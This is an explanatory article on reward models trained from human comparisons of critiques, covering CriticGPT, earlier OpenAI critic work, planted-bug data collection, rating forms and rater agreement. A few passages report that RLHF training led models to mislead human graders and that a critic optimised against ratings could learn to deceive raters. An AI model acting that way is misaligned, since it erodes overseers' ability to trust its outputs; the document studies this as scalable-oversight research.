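# Reward models trained on human comparisons of critiques

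## Critics, and why people are asked to compare critiques

In research on supervising language models, a critic is a model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique pointing out what is wrong with the answer. Developers want critics mainly to help the people who grade model outputs, because these graders miss mistakes. One way to train a critic is to have people rate several critiques of the same answer against each other, then fit a second model, called a reward model, to the ratings. The critic is then adjusted to write critiques that score highly with the reward model. The fullest published account of this method, from 2024, describes CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for computer code.

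### What a critic does

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the CriticGPT paper, gives an example in which the task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer works out the full path and checks whether it starts with the characters "/safedir". CriticGPT quotes the line containing this check and comments that it is insecure, because a user could get round it with a symbolic link or a directory with a similar name. (A file in "/safedir2" would pass.) CriticGPT also suggests a safer comparison. Most critiques in this format have several comments, each attached to a quoted passage, and the comments vary in quality. In the full critique of this answer, CriticGPT also objects that the function opens files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues concede that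 the critique overstates the issues other than the security hole.

People who grade answers often miss flaws like this one, and training a model can make them miss more. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a reading question and ten minutes to judge a program. In one set-up, people accepted 41% of the wrong reading answers before the model was trained on a stand-in for human approval, and 65% afterwards. The rate for wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. Training barely made the answers more correct.

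A critic can help graders find some of the flaws they would otherwise miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list every flaw they could find in short summaries. Raters working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the model-written summaries, compared with 78% for raters who also saw up to eight model-written critiques. Part of that increase could come from raters accepting bad suggestions, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help.

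McAleese and colleagues re-examined ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, they showed the critique to a reviewer, and in 24% of those cases the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the critic, because the reviewers who were shown critiques saw only answers in which it had reported a problem.

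### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to train a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good output but nobody can write down a rule for one. It has three steps:

1. People compare outputs. They see two or more outputs for the same prompt and say which is better.
2. A reward model learns the comparisons. This is usually a language model with its final stage altered to produce a single number, and training pushes the number for the preferred output above the number for the other.
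3. An algorithm optimises the policy, which is the name for the model under training. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the steps slightly differently. The first step is teaching the model to follow instructions, and collecting comparisons is part of training the reward model. Paul Christiano and colleagues brought learning from human comparisons to deep learning in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated agent and picked the better one. The researchers then fitted a reward function that made those choices likely, much as chess ratings predict who will win.

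Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than human raters can supply, so developers use a reward model that approximates the raters' judgement, mistakes included. For some tasks, they can now do without one. Lambert describes a newer kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks where a program can check whether an output is right, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. It is much harder to write a program that tests whether a critique is fair, complete and worth reading.

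The training setup hardly changes when raters compare critiques instead of answers. The prompt now contains a question and an answer, the policy is the critic, and the reward model scores a critique of that answer. The rater's job changes more. Raters can compare two answers by asking which one they would rather have received, but to compare two critiques they have to work out whether each claimed flaw is real, whether it matters, and whether both critiques miss something worse.

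These considerations can conflict. McAleese and colleagues imagine two critiques of a buggy program, where it isn't obvious which is better. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and the other raises two minor quibbles and makes no errors. Their rating form asked about such qualities separately and then asked for an overall rating, which the reward model learned to predict.

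### Is checking a flaw easier than finding it?

The method assumes that judging a critique is easier than writing one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) stated the general version: for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Easier here meant something like requiring less labour or fewer insights. The paper made an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can take as much work as giving it, but argued that the assumption holds again if the answer must include an explanation. Likewise, a critique that read only "this is wrong" would save the rater no work, whereas a comment on a quoted line gives the rater something specific to check.

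Leike and colleagues also proposed that models trained on human judgement could help people judge the next, harder task. Critics are a simple case of that proposal, and Saunders and colleagues defended them with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The analogy supposes that a person can do only a modest amount of computation and a model can do any amount. A model that learns by imitating people can then learn only what people can already work out. If people judge its answers instead, it can learn to solve problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check (the class that computer scientists call NP). Adding a critic extends this by one level, to problems where an answer is acceptable if there is no critique of it that a person would recognise as valid. The person has to judge the critiques but not come up with them. The analogy assumes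 that people recognise valid critiques reliably, which is in doubt.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a paper presenting solutions with annotated errors, offers the related hypothesis that in many fields it may be easier to identify the flaw in a wrong statement than to verify a right one. If so, critics help more with bad answers than with good ones. A rater who is told that line 12 fails on an empty list can check that line, but learns little when the critic reports no flaws.

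*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support. The study had 32 people with bachelor's degrees work on multiple-choice questions at different stages. At the first stage, people answered the questions. At the second, they saw two earlier answers with the reasoning, criticised them, and gave their own answer. At the third, they also saw two critiques and criticised those. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% across the three stages, while the time per question stayed at around 15 minutes.

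People at the later stages had more material to work from, though. A majority vote among first-stage answers took about the same total effort as one third-stage judgement and reached 82%, so more than half of the gain could have come from pooling answers. On harder mathematics, with answers and critiques from the 72-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 language model, people scored 44% alone, 69% when criticising the model's answers, 70% when criticising its critiques, and 66% one level further up. Nearly all the benefit came from criticising the model's answers. The experiment measured whether people reached the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether they can tell a true criticism from a false one.

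The assumption looks weakest when the rater has to rely on the critic for the relevant facts. Researchers have studied a similar arrangement, called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer in front of a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews these experiments and reports that when the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than when they heard two debaters on opposite sides. With human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the evidence. Training against ratings rewards a critic for whatever raters find convincing, so it could learn to mislead them even though nobody tells it to.

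Saunders and colleagues listed other cases where the assumption may fail. Raters may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one. Some questions lead only to further hard questions. For example, a critique of a plan to deal with climate change may depend on an economic forecast that the rater cannot check either. Some flaws may be impossible to put into words, in which case no critique will expose them.

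Raters also take shortcuts. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators sometimes rewarded model answers for fluency, length and apparent completeness, and so overlooked factual errors. They were judging answers, not critiques, but a long critique with many confident comments could mislead raters in the same way.

Even where checking is easier than finding, it still costs something. After the AAAI-26 conference tried out AI-written reviews of research papers, participants praised the reviews as thorough and actionable, as *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports, but they also complained of factual errors, and of nitpicking and verbosity that made extra work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, who built a later code reviewer at OpenAI, wrote the trade-off as a formula for the value of reporting a finding. In shorter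 symbols than theirs, it is:

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the finding is correct, $S$ is what a correct finding saves, $V$ is the human effort of checking it, whether or not it is correct, and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. A true comment about a typo in someone's private notebook can have negative value. Trębacz and colleagues also warn of the opposite failure, in which teams stop checking and treat a clean review as a guarantee.

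### Critics trained by imitation, 2022

McAleese and colleagues describe the work of Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, as the closest predecessor of CriticGPT. The critics in that earlier work dealt mostly with summaries. Raters wrote questions that each called for a summary of one aspect of a short story, Wikipedia article or web article, and the researchers trained a model to answer them. Raters then wrote critiques of the model's answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those critiques. For example, one question was about the setting of a story about a "king Steve". The answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

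In a third round, raters saw between 8 and 16 of the model's critiques of an answer and marked each one as helpful if it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming, and as unhelpful otherwise. This produced 41,724 training examples, compared with 15,277 for writing critiques of the summaries. The same model learned to predict these labels. Its helpfulness score for a critique was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

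The researchers used this score to select critiques, not to train the critic. They sampled several critiques of an answer and kept the one with the highest score, a method usually called best-of-N. When the model revised its summaries using critiques selected this way, the revisions seemed better than those it made without any critique, but revisions using unselected critiques did not. The results were noisy, and generating eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best may have worked better still.

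A yes-or-no label doesn't record how helpful a critique is. One summary in the paper's random samples concerns US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, and two of the model's critiques of it say only that "principals" should be "principles". Both got scores of 0.70 or more, and the rater marked both as helpful, which strictly speaking they were. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their score favoured nitpicks over severe problems. Raters had also ranked the helpful critiques, with about 75% agreement, and these rankings might have helped, but the researchers did not end up using them.

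Training a model to imitate human critiques also limits what it will write. Saunders and colleagues noted that their model was unlikely to write a critique that no human rater would have written. Reinforcement learning removes that limit, so a model can learn to write critiques that are better or worse than those human raters would write.

### CriticGPT and planted errors

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family. Like the 2022 critics, it took a question and an answer and produced a critique, but they trained it with RLHF. Contractors rated several critiques of each answer side by side. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings and used reinforcement learning to optimise the critic against it. Nearly all the questions and answers came from OpenAI's training pipeline for ChatGPT, filtered to cases where at least half of the answer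 was Python code.

OpenAI said in its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that it was starting to build such critics into its labelling work. Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT, and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that this earlier research had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their newer reviewer can search a whole code repository and run the code, and it checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI.

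Most of CriticGPT's training data came from answers with planted errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just caught it in code review. The instructions asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. Each contractor then compared critiques of the code they had altered.

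McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert errors into answers and describe them, because unaltered answers are poor material for comparing critiques. Many contain no serious flaw, so the critic learns little from critiques of them. When there is a flaw, raters may not notice that a critique missed it, or may be unable to verify an obscure claim, and style then sways their preferences. A rater who has the contractor's description of a real and serious error can easily see which critiques caught it, but still has to check each critique's other claims about the code with no description to consult.

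## What raters see and what they judge

McAleese and colleagues illustrate the raters' work with a very small program. A user has asked for a Python function that makes a list of n lists, and ChatGPT's answer correctly creates each inner list separately. The rater replaces that code with `[[]] * n`. The new version prints the same output, but all n entries are now the same list, so adding something to one adds it to all. The rater describes this error in a comment on the altered code, and the comment becomes the reference description. An existing critic then reviews the altered answer, and its only criticism is that the function's name is "not very descriptive". Because the critic missed the error, the rater can submit it; otherwise the rater would have had to insert a trickier one.

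The same rater then compared several critiques of the altered answer and filled in a form about each.

### Four critiques side by side

The rater saw four critiques at once. Models had written three of them, and McAleese and colleagues made the fourth from the rater's own description of the planted error. They called this one the "gold critique". They did not tell raters where any critique came from, so a rater could not score one higher or lower because of the model that wrote it.

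This can't have disguised the gold critique very well, since the rater had just written it. The gold critique was also noticeably short. Human critiques in the training data averaged 126 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while model-written critiques of the same answers averaged 310.

Raters tended to score their own critiques higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally judged a model's critique to be more helpful or more comprehensive than their own. When McAleese and colleagues tested their critics, they made sure that nobody rated a critique they had written. In the training data, however, the person who planted the error also compared the critiques. The inflated scores could have affected the reward model because the gold critiques were all much alike, each describing only what the rater had planted. A reward model fitted to those scores may score short critiques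 with one solid complaint higher than an independent rater would.

Raters saw the critiques together because they are more consistent when they score several critiques of one answer in one sitting than when they score critiques of different answers. McAleese and colleagues therefore relied on the order of the scores within each comparison. If a rater gave critique A a 1 for comprehensiveness and critique B a 2, the researchers counted B as more comprehensive, even though both scores were poor. They derived preferences between critiques from the overall ratings in the same way.

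### The questions on the form

Raters answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7, then explained their ratings in writing.

| Question | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Does the critique point out the known error? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
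| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it overall, relative to the others? | The worst critique | The best critique |

On every question except the overall one, a 4 meant "I'm unsure", so the scores on the first four questions mostly reflect how confident the rater was. A 6 for nitpicks means the rater was fairly sure the critique contained one, not that it contained many. The direction of the scale also changes partway down the form, so a 7 is favorable on the question about the known error but unfavorable on the one about nitpicks.

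The question about the known error measures critique-bug inclusion. If the rater had planted several errors, they answered it once for each error. With the reference description available, this is the easiest question on the form, and raters agreed on it most.

The question about missed problems measures comprehensiveness and is much harder for the rater to answer, because the rater has to know what the critique should have contained. The planted error helps to some extent, since a critique that doesn't mention a severe planted error isn't comprehensive. But ChatGPT's original code may have had other flaws, which a critique can miss even if it mentions the planted error. The rater has no description of those flaws and may not know they exist.

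OpenAI's announcement described nitpicks as "small complaints that are unhelpful". Whether a complaint is small depends on what the code is for. In one critique that McAleese and colleagues published, CriticGPT reviews functions for encrypting and decrypting a string. It comments that the decryption function returns raw bytes instead of text, which is a fair point because the task was to decrypt a string. It also comments that the code doesn't handle messages that aren't strings. Many raters would call that a nitpick, but someone who maintains a public library might not. McAleese and colleagues gave raters extra instructions about what each question meant and where the boundaries between the answers lay.

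Fake problems, which the paper elsewhere calls hallucinated bugs, can be harder to judge than nitpicks. Another published critique concerns an encryption program by a participant in a security study. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, had set programmers a series of security-related tasks, and McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on some of the solutions. CriticGPT made two specific comments on this one:

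- The program imports an encryption library, pycryptodome, under the name "Crypto" instead of its "preferred" name "Cryptodome", which risks a clash with an outdated and insecure library.
- The program throws away the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message.

McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but don't say which. It is probably the one about the library's name. Perry and colleagues counted a missing authentication check as a security mistake, and they describe a participant who made this mistake. The comment about the name is partly true, since the two libraries can clash, but pycryptodome normally uses the name "Crypto", and "Cryptodome" belongs to a separate edition of it. A rater who didn't know this would have to look it up. McAleese and colleagues say their contractors, who reported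 a median of five years' experience with Python, sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with particular libraries.

### Recall, precision and the overall rating

McAleese and colleagues compare the questions about the known error and about missed problems to recall, the share of real problems that a critic finds. A critic can score higher on both by writing long critiques that cover many points. The questions about nitpicks and fake problems are closer to precision, the share of reported problems that are real. Longer critiques tended to do worse on these.

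The resemblance to precision is loose, because raters recorded only whether a critique contained at least one fake problem. Suppose that every comment a critic makes has a 10% chance of being fake, independently of the others. The chance that a critique with $n$ comments contains at least one fake problem is then

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

which comes to 10% for one comment, 34% for four and 57% for eight. The critic is equally precise in all three cases, but its longest critiques look almost six times as bad as its shortest ones. To measure precision properly, someone has to judge each comment separately.

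Trębacz and colleagues had people evaluate OpenAI's newer code reviewer and reported how many comments it made on each proposed code change, how many were incorrect and how many were high-impact. They wanted developers to trust the reviewer, so they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers took 49 examples from HelpSteer3, a dataset that includes human critiques of model answers. They hand-labeled model-written critiques of the same answers as correct or incorrect and looked for an automatic measure that would predict these labels. One candidate used a language model to split the human and model critiques into separate points, then calculated precision and recall from their overlap. Another did the same using only the core points. Both measures treat the human critique as the standard,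 so a true point that the human overlooked counts against the model.

Of the two critiques that McAleese and colleagues imagined, the one that found the serious bug would get a 7 on the form for the known error (if that was the bug it found), but also a 7 for fake problems. The one with two quibbles would get a 1 on both and a 7 for nitpicks. These scores describe the critiques quite well, but none of them determines which critique is better.

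For the overall rating, McAleese and colleagues told raters to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. Raters could also consider style and general usefulness. The paper gives no weights for these qualities, so two raters could both follow the instructions even if one thought that a single false claim ruined a critique and the other would accept three false claims to learn about a security hole.

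Only the overall rating trained the reward model. The answers to the other questions let the researchers report measures such as how often each critic found known errors or hallucinated problems. Those questions may also have influenced the reward model indirectly, since a rater who has just decided whether a critique contains a fake problem is more likely to consider that in the overall rating. But if a critique came last among the four, the rating did not show whether it had missed the planted error, invented a different one or gone on for too long. The reward model could learn this only from patterns across many comparisons.

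The overall rating was also relative. If all four critiques were poor, the least poor could still get a 7.

### Scoring the "/safedir" critique

The critique of the "/safedir" program, which is supposed to open files only inside one directory, shows how the questions work together. The task comes from Perry and colleagues, who classed a solution as secure only if it blocked two ways of getting out of the directory. One is to put ".." in the path, which means "go up one level". The other is to use a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. ChatGPT's answer deals with ".." by working out the full path first, but it doesn't check where symbolic links lead, so by this standard it would be only partially secure.

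The mistake is common. Perry and colleagues gave some participants an AI coding assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and it often suggested checking whether the path started with "/safedir". Only 12% of participants with the assistant wrote a secure solution to this task, compared with 29% of those without it.

CriticGPT's comment about the path check therefore describes a real and serious flaw. Its two other specific comments are weaker:

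- The function opens files only for reading, which ignores cases where the user needs to write. CriticGPT adds that opening files "without a specific mode" could create vulnerabilities. The task didn't mention writing, and the code does specify a mode, namely reading.
- The function prints error messages, which could reveal sensitive details, and it catches every kind of error, which CriticGPT says could lead to "undefined behavior". There is something to the point about error messages, but after catching an error the function just prints a message and returns nothing.

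The critique ends by saying that all these issues "must be addressed".

The table below shows how a rater might score this critique, next to a shorter one with only the comment about the path check. The scores are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Nobody planted an error in this answer, so the table assumes that the rater had a reference description of the faulty path check. It also assumes that the other two critiques in the comparison missed that flaw.

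| Question | Full critique | Path-check comment only |
|---|---|---|
| Known error included | 7 | 7 |
| Severe problems missed (7 = none) | 6 | 6 |
| At least one nitpick | 7 | 1 |
| At least one fake problem | 5 | 1 |
| Conciseness | 3 | 7 |
| Overall, relative to the others | 5 | 7 |

The 5 for fake problems is the most debatable score. The warning about opening files without a specific mode is false for this code, but a lenient rater could read it as an exaggerated version of a true remark about reading and writing. The form had no question about exaggeration, so a rater who noticed it had to treat the comment as a nitpick or a fake problem, or lower the overall rating.

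The full critique's overall rating depends entirely on the other three critiques. Here it gets a 5 because two of them missed the security hole. If all three had described the hole and said nothing else, the same critique could have ranked last and received a 1.

The form also had no question about suggested fixes. CriticGPT describes the flaw correctly, but its suggested fix is incomplete. It recommends a Python function that compares paths folder by folder, which would stop someone from using a directory called "/safedir2" but not from using a symbolic link, unless the program also resolved links first. A rater could take this into account only under general usefulness.

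Good suggestions matter more in critiques meant to improve answers than in critiques meant to help graders. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics to help improve answers. They had people compare critiques of 200 answers and give their main reason for preferring one. The options included accuracy, thoroughness, clarity and constructiveness.

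### The 2022 labels and the problem with nitpicks

The raters who worked for Saunders and colleagues in 2022 judged smaller units of text. Each critique was supposed to raise a single issue, and to be more specific than "This answer could be better". Besides the basic label of helpful or unhelpful, Saunders and colleagues tried several additions:

- **Clearly helpful.** Raters sometimes marked whether a critique was unambiguously helpful as opposed to nit-picky.
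- **Severity.** The levels were minor, medium, major and critical, and each was meant to be about twice as severe as the one before.
- **Category.** Raters marked whether a flaw concerned coverage (the summary left out relevant information), accuracy (it gave incorrect information), coherence (it was badly written or confusing) or something else.

Raters gave a severity to each critique they wrote, but only sometimes recorded severity and category when judging the model's critiques. If none of the critiques was helpful, raters also had to say whether a helpful one existed, and they could write it. These responses gave the researchers some information about what the model had missed, much as the comprehensiveness question did later.

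Unlike the CriticGPT form, the severity scale gives a rough way to weigh flaws against each other. If each level is twice as severe as the last, a critique that finds one critical flaw counts for as much as one that finds eight minor ones. The scale doesn't set a penalty for false claims, though. A false critique counts only as unhelpful, even though the reader may have spent ten minutes finding out that it was false.

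The 2022 helpfulness score ignored severity. It effectively estimated how likely a rater was to accept a critique, which tends to favour nitpicks because raters are often most likely to accept trivial complaints. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rater is 95% likely to accept a complaint about a spelling mistake and 60% likely to accept a claim that the summary gets a crucial fact wrong. The spelling complaint would score higher. Multiplying each probability by severity, with 1 for a minor flaw and 8 for a critical one, would give the spelling complaint 0.95 and the factual one 4.8.

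Saunders and colleagues raised their suspicion about nitpicks to explain an experiment with pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading. To pick out the honest summary, they either asked the model directly whether each summary had any flaws, or generated several critiques of each summary and took the highest helpfulness score as evidence against that summary. The critique method improved with more critiques but never did as well as the direct question. A preference for nitpicks would explain this result, because almost any summary contains something to nitpick, so a good nitpick is little evidence of which summary is misleading. They had other possible explanations and did not test this one.

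One of their published samples fits the suspicion. The model was asked what an article reports about measures against the coronavirus, and it wrote in its summary that the city was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from virus hotspots. One critique, which got a helpfulness score of 0.78, points out that the article doesn't claim this. Another, which got 0.89, says only that the last sentence of the summary is irrelevant. Raters marked both as helpful. The misstatement about the ship is surely the worse flaw, but it takes longer to check because the rater has to go back to the article. This is a single example from a small random sample, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

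The suspicion also fits the results from raters who saw the model's critiques. They found more flaws at every level of severity than raters who worked alone, but the largest increase was in minor flaws.

Saunders and colleagues expected it would help to train a model on severity, or a reward model on preferences between critiques. CriticGPT's reward model was trained on such preferences. A rater comparing four critiques can rank a serious finding above a spelling complaint even if both are valid. Whether raters did so depended on how each weighed a critique's different qualities.

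### Quality control and the amount of data

McAleese and colleagues asked for a written rationale partly to check the raters' work. A second, more experienced person reviewed a random selection of tasks, covering 14% of the median rater's tasks. Raters could also ask questions about the guidance or individual tasks in a Slack channel. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues instead gave about 5% of tasks to ten raters each and looked at how far their rankings agreed.

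A reviewer who reads a rater's rationale can see that the rater misunderstood what counts as a nitpick, or didn't look at the code. Giving the same task to ten raters shows whose judgments differ from the others'. Neither check helps much when all the raters make the same mistake, such as believing a plausible comment about a library that none of them knows well.

The CriticGPT paper gives the size of the training data in total tokens, along with the average lengths of questions, answers and critiques. Dividing each total by the corresponding average gives the approximate number of each. For example, the questions whose answers contained planted errors totaled 798,900 tokens and averaged about 110 tokens each, so there were about 7,300 of them.

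| | Unmodified answers | Answers with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | About 5,700 | About 7,300 |
| Model-written critiques | About 23,000 | About 22,000 |
| Human critiques | None | About 7,300 |
| Average length of a model-written critique | 226 tokens | 310 tokens |
| Average length of a human critique | – | 126 tokens |

Raters compared four critiques of each answer. For answers with planted errors, models wrote three of the critiques and a human wrote one. For unmodified answers, models wrote all four, since there was no planted error on which to base a gold critique. Raters compared about 52,000 critiques of 13,000 answers over several months. The researchers kept changing the models that wrote the critiques during that time, so many critiques came from weaker or smaller critics than the final one.

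McAleese and colleagues write that the "large majority" of their training data came from answers with planted errors. By these figures, it was only about 56% of the answers, or 60% of the critique text. Raters had to compare critiques of the remaining 5,700 answers without a reference description.

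## How far raters agree on which critique is better

Without a reference description, raters often disagreed about which critique was better. McAleese and colleagues measured this in an appendix on inter-rater agreement, which is how often two raters judging the same pair of critiques prefer the same one. Low agreement means that many of the preferences in the training data would have been reversed if someone else had done the rating, though even high agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right.

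### The CriticGPT agreement study

McAleese and colleagues first measured agreement on each question on the rating form, using critiques of answers with planted errors. Raters agreed most on critique-bug inclusion, probably because that question is more objective, as the researchers suggest. Agreement was clearly lower on other questions, such as whether the critique contained a nitpick or was comprehensive.

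The researchers then checked how often two raters who had judged the same two critiques preferred the same one overall, and broke any ties at random. Agreement was low for code answers from ChatGPT's training data that had received low ratings but were otherwise unselected. It was markedly higher for answers with planted errors, where raters saw the reference description. The paper shows both results as bars and doesn't state the percentages.

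The low agreement on the first set is striking because someone had already given each answer a low rating, so most presumably had real flaws for a critique to find or miss.

It is less certain that the reference description caused the improvement on the second set, because the errors also differed. Planted errors were more severe on average than the naturally occurring errors that raters had caught in ChatGPT's answers, and a severe error creates a bigger gap in quality between a critique that mentions it and one that doesn't. A cleaner test would give two groups of raters the same answers and critiques, and show the description to only one group. Still, McAleese and colleagues suspected that critics trained without planted errors did badly because agreement was low.

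### Critiques are no easier to rank than answers

In the 2022 work, raters agreed on which critique was better 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on the summaries themselves. Saunders and colleagues list this among their limitations.

A much larger study of scientific peer review found the same pattern. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked participants in NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference, to score reviews of submitted papers, and collected 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. When two people had scored the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better 28–32% of the time, depending on whether the question was about overall quality or a particular criterion. Reviewers at the 2016 conference disagreed about papers 25–30% of the time.

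These results are evidence against the hope that people can judge critiques more reliably than the work itself, but they don't refute it. The raters in 2022 ranked only critiques they had already marked as helpful. This excluded comparisons between a valid critique and an invalid one, which should be the easiest, and left raters to decide which valid critique was more useful. The summaries were also fairly easy to judge without help, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge. Judging critiques rather than answers should have a bigger advantage on tasks where people judge the answers badly.

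Raters didn't always agree about whether a critique was valid either. In the experiment with deliberately flawed summaries, the person who wrote each summary later checked the critiques other raters had submitted. The writers accepted 73% of critiques from raters who worked alone and 71% from raters who had help from a model.

### Is it true, and does it matter?

Some newer studies ask people to judge individual criticisms, which helps show where they disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists said whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they said whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist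 independently judged the same criticisms.

| Question | Criticisms judged twice | Same label | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? (yes or no) | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? (yes or no) | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The last two columns both correct for chance but give very different impressions. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $A$ with the agreement $C$ that would arise by chance, given how often each rater uses each label:

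$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Most of the criticisms in this study were correct. If two scientists each marked a random 89% of them correct, they would still agree about 80% of the time, so the observed agreement of 85.8% is only a small improvement over chance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1 because its estimate of chance agreement penalises lopsided labels much less. By that measure, the scientists agreed almost perfectly about correctness but only moderately about significance.

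The lower figure matters for training a critic because raters need to catch the rare false criticisms. The scientists, who were specialists in the relevant subfields, mostly agreed that most criticisms were correct, but they often disagreed about which ones were incorrect. If both scientists rejected criticisms at the same rate, the figures for correctness imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only a little over a third of the time.

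Studies of code review report higher agreement, mainly on narrower questions. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), three human experts and three model-based judges examined 100 code reviews and marked which known issues each review found. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, and from 0.61 to 0.76 when the human experts classified the type of issue. This fits the CriticGPT finding that agreement is highest when raters know which error to look for. *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.74 between two people who rated generated comments for readability, accuracy and whether they fitted the intended category of issue.

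Even a kappa of 0.74 is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the statistic the researchers used. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compares human ratings of code-review comments with a language model's. For ratings of clarity, the ordinary kappa was 0.64. A weighted version, which penalizes a one-point difference much less than a large one, was 0.97 on the same ratings. Weighting makes sense if the scores themselves matter. A high weighted kappa is less reassuring if researchers use only the order of the scores, as they did for CriticGPT, because a one-point difference can reverse a preference.

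### Why raters disagree

Sometimes one rater can check a claim and another can't. CriticGPT's comment about the "preferred" name of an encryption library would look like a fake problem to a rater who knew the library and like useful advice to one who didn't. If neither rater knew the library, each would have to decide how much to trust a confident comment.

Omissions cause a different kind of disagreement, because nothing in the critique draws attention to them. *DeepCRCEval* (2024), a study of how to evaluate code-review comments, compared human evaluators with language models and found similar trends on most criteria, with the exception of completeness. The researchers attribute this exception to the difficulty people have in spotting unmentioned issues in limited time. If a critique misses one severe flaw that nobody planted in the answer, and each of two raters independently has a 30%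 chance of noticing it, exactly one will notice it 42% of the time, and they will disagree about whether the critique is comprehensive. Both will miss it 49% of the time and wrongly agree that the critique is comprehensive.

Raters who accept the same facts can still weigh them differently. Suppose two raters both give a critique 5 points for finding a severe error and subtract 1 for each nitpick, but one subtracts 3 for a false claim and the other subtracts 8. A critique that finds one severe error and makes one false claim gets 2 points from the first rater and −3 from the second. A critique with only two nitpicks gets −2 from both, so the first rater prefers the critique that found the error and the second prefers the one with only nitpicks.

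Goldberg and colleagues estimated how much differences in evaluators' priorities affected their ratings of peer reviews. The evaluators scored each review overall and for understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. The researchers fitted a single rule to predict the overall score from the other four, and its predictions were off by about 0.45 points on average on the seven-point scale. This error includes any carelessness as well as real differences in priorities. It isn't large, but it could easily change the order of two reviews of similar quality.

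CriticGPT's raters disagreed on the separate questions about nitpicks and comprehensiveness, as well as on the overall rating. Different priorities can't explain all of this disagreement, because raters who differed only in their priorities would have agreed on the separate questions.

Some raters are also more generous than others. Comparisons correct for this, since a generous rater adds roughly the same amount to every critique. But generosity may be the smaller source of disagreement. Goldberg and colleagues modelled each score as the sum of the review's quality, the evaluator's general leniency and a remainder specific to that evaluator and review. The remainder varied about one and a half times as much as quality did, and comparing reviews doesn't remove it.

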